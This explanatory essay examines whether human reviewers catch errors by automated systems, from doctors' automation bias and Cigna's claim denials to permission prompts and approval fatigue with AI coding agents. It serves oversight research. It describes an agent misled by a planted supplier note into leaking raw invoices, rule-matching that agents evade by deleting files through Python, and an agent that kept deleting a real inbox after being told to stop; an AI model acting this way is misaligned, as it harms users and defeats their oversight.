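Wrong AI advice can mislead even doctors who have learned to evaluate AI critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

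Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the gap on the cases with planted errors was about 29 percentage points.

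That gap exaggerates the harm done by the wrong advice, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Doctors can also make the same mistake as the software without seeing its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' diagnoses matched a wrong AI suggestion 56.9% of the time when they saw it and 40.4% of the time when they did not. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for about 16 points of the 56.9%, and the other matches would probably have happened anyway.

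Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A good system would be wrong far less often than the 30% in those 40 suggestions, and radiologists could then miss an even larger share of its errors, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely occur (the prevalence effect).

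Some reviewers judge a case correctly but still follow the machine when it is wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images and recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee had categorised the image correctly, the trainee still changed the recommendation to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases.

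Doctors can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If both draw on the same X-ray, whatever misled one may have misled the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. A reviewer can therefore reject too many correct answers and still be too confident when the AI's answer matches their own.

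### Whether a reviewer improves on the machine

A reviewer may catch some of the machine's errors but introduce others by overruling correct answers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments to see which effect is larger. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the setups, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

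People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one team's experiments in which people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. When classifying images of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

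In these experiments, adding a human reviewer to a system that outperformed people made decisions less accurate on average. This is a problem for anyone who adopts a system because it outperforms people and then requires human approval of its decisions. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so they now probably outperform people at more of these tasks.

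Average accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose a reviewer prevents one wrongful eviction but delays ten harmless payments by a day. The reviewer has made nine more errors than the machine would have made alone, but may still be worth having. An organisation that wants a reviewer to catch serious errors needs to know whether the reviewer does so, which average accuracy does not show.

### Whether explanations help

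Showing a reviewer the machine's reasoning can make a wrong answer more persuasive, although designers often hope it will help the reviewer notice the error. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results for explanations. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases, either without AI help or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5.0 points, and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses raised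 it by 2.5, but both of these gains could be due to chance.

The step-by-step format did not clearly help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses, though. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw the brief output. Those who saw the ranked list gave GPT-4's wrong first choice 80% of the time.

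Part of the 12-point gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The step-by-step group still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Step-by-step explanations seem to have made radiologists more accurate overall, but the study does not show that the explanations made radiologists better at catching the AI's errors.

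Explanations may work better when people learn afterwards whether each decision was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues combined and found that only 10 of 74 gave participants this feedback. When participants got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants got both, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, although that difference could be due to chance.

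The explanation is plausible, because feedback lets people learn which of the AI's arguments to trust. But no study in the set assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the results. Feedback is also hard to provide in many real jobs. For example, an official who wrongly approves a decision to refuse someone a benefit may never hear about the error.

### An insurer's mass denials

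Cigna's review of medical bills is one of the best-documented cases of mass approval. Its software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. Cigna pays automatically if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to one of its doctors, who can approve a denial.

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and one denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor described the job as "click and submit" and estimated that a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

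Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, it said PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. The review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care, and Cigna said most patients do not pay more as a result. It also said its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

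Patients have sued, alleging that the doctors' approval was "superficial rubber-stamping". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The judge has dismissed one of the patients' three claims and let some of the patients pursue the other two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026 and proposed to continue arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can be a class action. No court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

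Cigna sends its doctors up to 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. At 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 takes one minute. A doctor might be able to skim a list of mismatched codes in that time, but could not read 50 patients' records. The dispute is therefore partly about what the doctors were supposed to check. If they had to confirm that the codes did not match, their signatures added almost nothing because the software had already done that, but a minute was far too short if they had to judge whether each patient needed the test.

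Reading a patient's record can change the decision. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer who examined his medical record found that the test was justified, and Cigna paid. In an internal document obtained by ProPublica, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

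### What an approval rate shows

Cigna's 94% is the share of claims that the software paid without involving a doctor, so it does not show how often doctors refused to sign a denial. Even if they signed almost every one, that alone would not prove that they signed without proper review, because the right approval rate depends on how often the software's denials are correct.

A reviewer who approves 97% of a system's decisions could be perfect if the system is 97% accurate. If the system is only 70% accurate, a perfect reviewer would approve 70%, so this reviewer has let most of the errors through. The table shows four reviewers who each approve 970 of 1,000 decisions. The random reviewers refuse 30 decisions without looking at them.

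| System accuracy | Reviewer | Errors refused | Correct decisions refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Perfect | 30 of 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 97% | Random | 1 of 30 | 29 | 3% |
| 70% | Best possible at this approval rate | 30 of 300 | 0 | 10% |
| 70% | Random | 9 of 300 | 21 | 3% |

If a reviewer approves 97% of the decisions of a system that is 97% accurate, the approval rate can't be used to judge the reviewer's skill, because a perfect reviewer and one who refuses 3% of decisions at random would both have that rate. If the system is only 70% accurate, the same approval rate means that the reviewer catches at most 10% of errors. The catch rate cannot be higher than the refusal rate divided by the system's error rate. A high approval rate is therefore evidence of poor review only when there is independent evidence that the system makes many more errors than the reviewer makes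 refusals.

Even if an automated system is accurate, a reviewer who approves every decision will eventually look suspicious. If the system is 97% accurate and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes 100 decisions in a row without an error is about 5%. For 500 decisions, the chance is less than one in a million.

Review time can be better evidence than the approval rate of whether reviewers check decisions. A reviewer who spends two seconds on a file that takes at least five minutes to read has not read it, however accurate the system is. A long review proves much less, because the reviewer may have spent the time looking for reasons to agree.

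### Measuring whether the check works

The most direct test is to mix decisions known to be wrong into reviewers' normal work and count how many they refuse. The organisation also needs to count how many correct decisions they refuse. There have to be enough known errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 33 out of 50, the measured rate is 66%, but the true rate could easily be from about 53% to 79%.

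If planting errors is impractical or unsafe, independent experts can reassess a random sample of the approved cases without seeing the machine's answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that hospitals record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Hospitals can then count how often the AI turned a correct decision into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. Asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the machine's answer may also improve the check itself.

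A low catch rate can have several causes, and identifying the right one takes further evidence. If reviewers catch many more of the same errors when they don't see the machine's answer, automation bias or anchoring is a likely explanation. If they do much better with more time or full access to the file, the working conditions are at fault. If they identify errors in private but approve the decisions anyway, they may fear the consequences of refusing or lack the authority to do so.

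Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove when the right answer is difficult or impossible to establish, as it is for many decisions. An employer who rejects a job applicant, for example, never finds out how well that person would have done the job. An organisation can still test reviewers by planting clear factual mistakes, such as a file that belongs to someone else, but a reviewer who catches those may miss subtler errors.

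Cigna could check its doctors' reviews by adding to their batches some claims whose codes don't match but whose medical records show that the patient needed the test. If the doctors signed those denials as readily as the rest, their approval would offer no protection against this kind of error, even if they spent several minutes on each claim instead of 1.2 seconds.

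## Confirmation prompts for AI agents

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who reviewed claims as part of their job, people who use an AI agent review its commands while trying to get something else done. A wrong answer usually damages their own files, so they have a strong motive to check carefully, but checking interrupts their work. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve actions as they came up.

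### From a proposed command to a running one

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to install a project from the internet. The agent's language model can only write text, so it writes a command, such as "python3 setup.py". A surrounding program, called the harness, checks the command against a list of rules. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule blocks a command, an allow rule approves it in advance, and an ask rule requires the user to confirm it. In Manual mode, Claude Code also asks the user about most other commands that change files or reach the network.

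When the user sees the command and answers yes, the harness runs it with the user's own access to the computer and returns the output to the model, which writes the next command. Zhong and colleagues point out that a session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. In *One Prompt, Ten Commands*, Trent (2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) that agents requested in four weeks. About 132,000 user instructions led to these requests, an average of nearly ten commands each. Many of the commands would not have needed approval, but the ratio shows how quickly approval prompts can accumulate.

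The rules have a basic weakness because they match the text of a command rather than its effect. If a user forbids "rm", the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete files with a line of Python.

### Short commands with hidden effects

Like the rules, the user can't always tell from a command what it will do. "python3 setup.py" names a script without showing its contents, so a user who approves it authorises whatever the script does. "cargo build", a routine command for building a program, can run code from any outside package the program uses. Zhong and colleagues explain that if one of those packages is malicious, its code could read the user's private login key while the prompt showed only "cargo build".

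A command's effect can also depend on the folder it runs in. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", which is harmless in one folder and harmful in another because each folder's files define what "clean" does. Grigorev's "terraform destroy" was dangerous for a similar reason.

Sometimes the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices.

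Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats. The table shows the share of requests that participants approved.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% |
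| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% |

These figures imply that d′, a measure of how well participants told dangerous requests from harmless ones, rose from about 1.3 with the first format to 1.8 with the last. Greater suspicion of all requests would not alone explain this rise. The difference between the last two formats could be due to chance, but much of the failure with the ordinary prompt seems to come from missing information, which participants could not have obtained by paying more attention to the prompt.

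### One answer, many commands

Many prompts also include an option to turn off later prompts for similar commands. The Codex prompt described earlier, which was about replacing one word in one file, included the choice "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", a command that edits files directly. A user who picks this option has judged only one edit. The harness stores only a text pattern, without the user's reasons for approving, so the permission also covers later edits with different contents in different files.

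Some permission rules cover almost everything. A Claude Code rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program without a prompt, including one that deletes files, sends data or starts other programs. Approving a plan can also remove later prompts. Claude Code's option "Yes, and use auto mode" accepts the plan and leaves later actions to an automatic classifier.

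Wang and colleagues argue that these permissions tend to accumulate, because each "always allow" widens what the agent may do and products have no principled way of narrowing it again. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) also warn designers in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference.

People who have not yet faced many prompts seem reluctant to decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people from outside the software industry set rules for an agent that would handle a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask".

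Participants who set rules stopped 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, while those who reviewed each action individually stopped 60%. The rule-setting group personally approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. People who have set rules may assume that any request that still reaches them is acceptable, but the experiment did not test this. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

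### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents that misused files. In 158 of them, an agent caused confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing harm. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% described permanent loss of at least some data or another irreversible effect, such as a leaked password.

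Failed user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information, with six cases in both groups. The two problems are connected, since people are more likely to turn off uninformative prompts. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 cases and limitations of the harness to 218, so failed user review was rarely the only cause.

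These counts cannot measure how often people catch a bad action at the prompt, because people seldom publish a report when they refuse a prompt and carry on working. They also cannot measure how much riskier it is to work without prompts, because that would require knowing how many people do so without mishap. The researchers used an AI agent to help classify the reports, but they labelled 100 by hand and reviewed its output for the rest.

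### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, and the same is true of people who review automated decisions.

Anthropic contrasts this with plans, which Claude Code can present for approval before it changes any files. Users reject 39% of these plans. A plan is easier to judge than a stream of commands because it is written in ordinary language and appears once, before the work starts. But rejecting a plan often means asking for a better one, and the option reads "No, keep planning". The gap between 3% and 39% therefore partly reflects the different purposes of rejection, not just differences in attention.

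Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It also found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools that allowed nearly as much. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

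Users have a practical reason to do this. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took about 16 seconds with a short description and 39 seconds with a full log of earlier steps. At that pace, 100 prompts a day would take about 27 minutes with short descriptions or 65 minutes with full logs. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

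More prompts may make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. The second covers more actions, but its routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous one. The paper supports this argument with a model of fatigue, not an experiment on people. Attackers can also exploit tired reviewers.

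Developers' own accounts suggest that many of them check some permission requests more carefully than others. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about these requests and let them choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to save effort if developers can tell from the prompt which requests do those things, but they can't tell from a command like "python3 setup.py".

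Developers who carefully review the code that agents write do not seem to be more careful when approving agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Nor were developers more careful if they had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents. Of those who had, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

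### One dangerous command in a working session

Anthropic's experiment measured what people approve rather than what they say they do. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

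The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Those who saw it early in the session refused about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5%. Anthropic tested the classifier behind auto mode on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Its block rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

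| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone and 800 more than the person alone.

Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused 13.6%, or about 16. They caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards to estimate the remaining risk assumes independence, so it would understate the risk here. Even 16 refusals would have raised the total number of commands caught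 only to about 953. To reach 99%, testers would have had to refuse 106 of the 116.

The testers saw doubtful commands mixed in with routine ones, so the result does not show how people would perform if they saw only the commands that a classifier flagged as doubtful. They would face fewer prompts, and a larger share would be dangerous, both of which should help.

### How far to trust the experiment

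Anthropic sells the product that replaces the human check, and it benefits when agents run for longer without interruption. It published the results to explain why new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans would use the classifier by default from 14 August 2026, and it included enough counts for others to check the overlap. According to its current documentation, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue makes constant approval unsafe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material that agents read.

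The 13.6% figure may be too low for people working on their own files, because the testers had no project of their own at stake. Someone whose only copy of a thesis is in the folder has more reason to read the prompt. But the figure could also be too high, because people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise than one like Grigorev's, which looked sensible. It is not clear which effect is larger.

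Each tester saw only one danger, so the average is consistent with two different groups. Every tester might catch about one danger in seven, or one tester in seven might read every prompt while the rest read none. In the second case, choosing reviewers well would help a lot. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to show each tester several dangers, but that would make danger less rare and might put testers on their guard.

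The fall from 17% to 5% fits both habituation and the prevalence effect, since testers had by then seen dozens of harmless prompts. However, Anthropic does not report how many testers had answered 50 prompts or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If the timing was not random, people who click quickly may have answered more prompts before the swap, leaving more careless testers in the late group.

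Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so the results cannot distinguish failure to recognise danger from reluctance to refuse. If testers refused harmless commands at the 3% rate seen in ordinary use, their d′ was about 0.8, and those who had answered 50 prompts did little better than someone who refused 3% of commands at random. This estimate is rough because the 3% figure comes from different people doing different work.

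The experiment may also miss the main advantage of asking the user. Wang and colleagues argue that people remain necessary because only the user knows what they intended. One person may want an agent to delete a folder that another would need to keep. The experiment did not test this knowledge, because it used a command that would be dangerous in any project, and testers in an artificial environment had little such knowledge to use. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with its results, because someone who expects danger and checks one important request is in a different position from a tester answering the fiftieth routine prompt.

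### Independent measurements

Other studies have found higher catch rates, but in conditions that make danger easier to notice. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. 7% of players approved every command.

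| Source | Participants | How common the dangerous or unauthorised requests were | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wauters | Players of an online game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry, approving every action | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with an ordinary prompt | Half | 45% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |

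The gap between the last row and the others fits the prevalence effect, but the studies also differ in their participants and tasks. Wauters's players knew they were looking for threats. Some of the unauthorised actions in Yan's study were arguably helpful, and 30 of the 34 participants approved one of these, phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the share of unauthorised actions that participants stopped rises to 68%. Hossain and colleagues chose requests whose danger often lay in earlier steps, which may explain why their participants caught fewer even though half the requests were unsafe.

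These three studies confirm that people approve many dangerous requests even when such requests are common, but they do not confirm Anthropic's 13.6% figure, because none of them tested a single dangerous command hidden among many routine ones.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study of how this changes with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users, who were also more likely to let the agent work without approving each action. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

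Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* counters that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Independent logs of real coding sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026) show interruptions in 3.5–5.2% of turns, with little change over time. Users much more often waited until the agent had finished and then objected or asked for corrections, which they did after about 46% of prompts.

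Users who interrupt an agent in a larger share of turns are not necessarily supervising it more closely, because their turns may contain more actions. In a hypothetical example, a new user has turns of 10 actions and interrupts 5% of turns, while an experienced user has turns of 20 actions and interrupts 9% of turns. The new user interrupts once every 200 actions, and the experienced user once every 222.

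Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

Interrupting a command that deletes files works only if the person acts within moments and the agent obeys. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

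## Ways to make a human check work better

A user who supervises an agent by interrupting it has to be watching at the right moment. Designers can instead decide when the agent stops and asks, what it shows, and who answers.

### Asking at better moments

Frequent checks tire people, while a single check at the end lets one early error spoil all the work after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the choice between them as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight participants each supervise agents on five tasks. Most participants followed the same routine. They compared the result with what they wanted (confirmation). If it was wrong, they searched the agent's history from the start for the first bad step (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while it repeated the work from there (redo).

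The model places checks so that the whole routine takes as little time as possible. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C + P₀ × V(j) + Σ Pₘ × (D + K + R + V(m − 1))

C is the time to confirm the result. P₀ is the chance that every step since step i was correct, and V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end with the best remaining schedule. The sum runs over each step m from i + 1 to j, and Pₘ is the chance that the first error is at step m. If it is, the user spends time D inspecting steps i + 1 to m and time K explaining the correction, and the agent spends time R redoing steps m to j. The formula includes V(m − 1) because the redone steps can fail again.

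Take a task of two steps, with invented times: 10 seconds to confirm, 5 to inspect a step and 60 to redo one. Correction takes the same expected time under either schedule, so the example omits it. Each step goes right 80% of the time. For the second step alone,

V(1) = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + V(1)), so V(1) = 28.75 seconds.

Checking after each step costs this twice, or 57.5 seconds. With one check at the end,

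T(0, 2) = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 120 + T(0, 2)) + 0.16 × (10 + 60 + 28.75), so T(0, 2) = 63.5 seconds.

The 0.2 is the chance that the first step fails and the agent must redo both, and the 0.16 is the chance that the first step succeeds and the second fails. Two checks save six seconds here. If each step goes right 90% of the time, one check is faster, taking 33.8 seconds compared with 36.7 for two.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the model's checks. The model's schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the error came late.

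These results concern time and preference, not the prevention of harm. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. The model also added checks to a system that had only one. Many coding agents already prompt users too often, and no participant tried a schedule that removed prompts. The model optimistically assumes that users recognise an error when they reach it. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials.

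A more basic limit is that these checks come after the agent has acted. That works for a shopping cart, which the user can still correct, but nobody can undo the deletion of a file's only copy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions count money and risk as well as time, and require a check for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. A sensible division would be for the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible and let reversible work accumulate for review. Mitchell and colleagues propose reviewing work in batches, with the agent showing all its changes together after it finishes a unit of work, but they report no test of the idea.

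### Showing consequences instead of commands

Fewer prompts help little if the user still can't tell what each approval will do. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants approved the fewest unsafe requests with a display that quotes the user's original restriction above the exact file and recipient. One sentence then connects the pending action to its history. In the invoice example, the user reads that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the events that support this. The display doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to check it against the restriction.

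Most of the improvement over an ordinary prompt came from supplying the missing facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence, rather than listing them in a plain log, cut unsafe approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. The arrangement saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log. The median decision still took 17 seconds longer than with an ordinary prompt, which would add 28 minutes a day at 100 prompts, so the display makes sense mainly for actions that could do serious damage.

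The check also depends on software that can work out the consequence of an agent's action. Hossain and colleagues tested their software on 120 violations. It identified 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. When it could see only part of the agent's activity, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. A confident summary that leaves out the danger could mislead a user more than the raw command would. The researchers recommend an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries but have not yet run one.

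### Approving a plan

Users can approve a whole plan at the start, when changing course is easy, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see. But a plan describes only what the agent intends to do. In the invoice case, the user could have approved a good plan before the supplier's note misled the agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to its later actions.

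People can also accept a plan without thinking about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with a plan and a draft by an AI system. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both did not help further and may have been counterproductive.

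Participants nevertheless rated the what-if exercise as more helpful, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the weaker method. The experiment compared ways of reviewing plans for documents, so it doesn't show whether approving a plan prevents more harm than approving each action.

A question about assumptions might have helped Grigorev, who based his approval on an unstated belief about which state file was in the folder. But it would have helped only if it had prompted him to look in the folder rather than just write down what he already believed.

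### Planting known dangers

Airport screeners may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. When a screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the software had added one. If it had, the screener examines the bag's image again with the fake removed.

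Planting fake threats means screeners see threats more often, which should make them more willing to report one. In the earlier example of a rational reviewer, the best catch rate was 6% when one request in 100,000 was dangerous and 77% when one in 1,000 was. Planting about 100 fake dangers among every 100,000 requests would produce that increase if reviewers minded missing a fake as much as missing a real danger, but they would also refuse 10% of harmless requests instead of 0.02%.

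The increase in false alarms may be smaller in practice. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched displays of similar letters for targets that rarely appeared. In four experiments, planted targets raised detection of the real ones without a measurable increase in false alarms. But false alarms were so rare that the researchers could not calculate d′ or the criterion.

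The benefit was also narrow. In one of the experiments, 81 students looked for either of two letters, one of which appeared in 80% of the planted displays. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye-tracking showed that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often. Planting only file deletions might likewise make users better at stopping deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples from a broad category, such as weapons, would have a wider effect.

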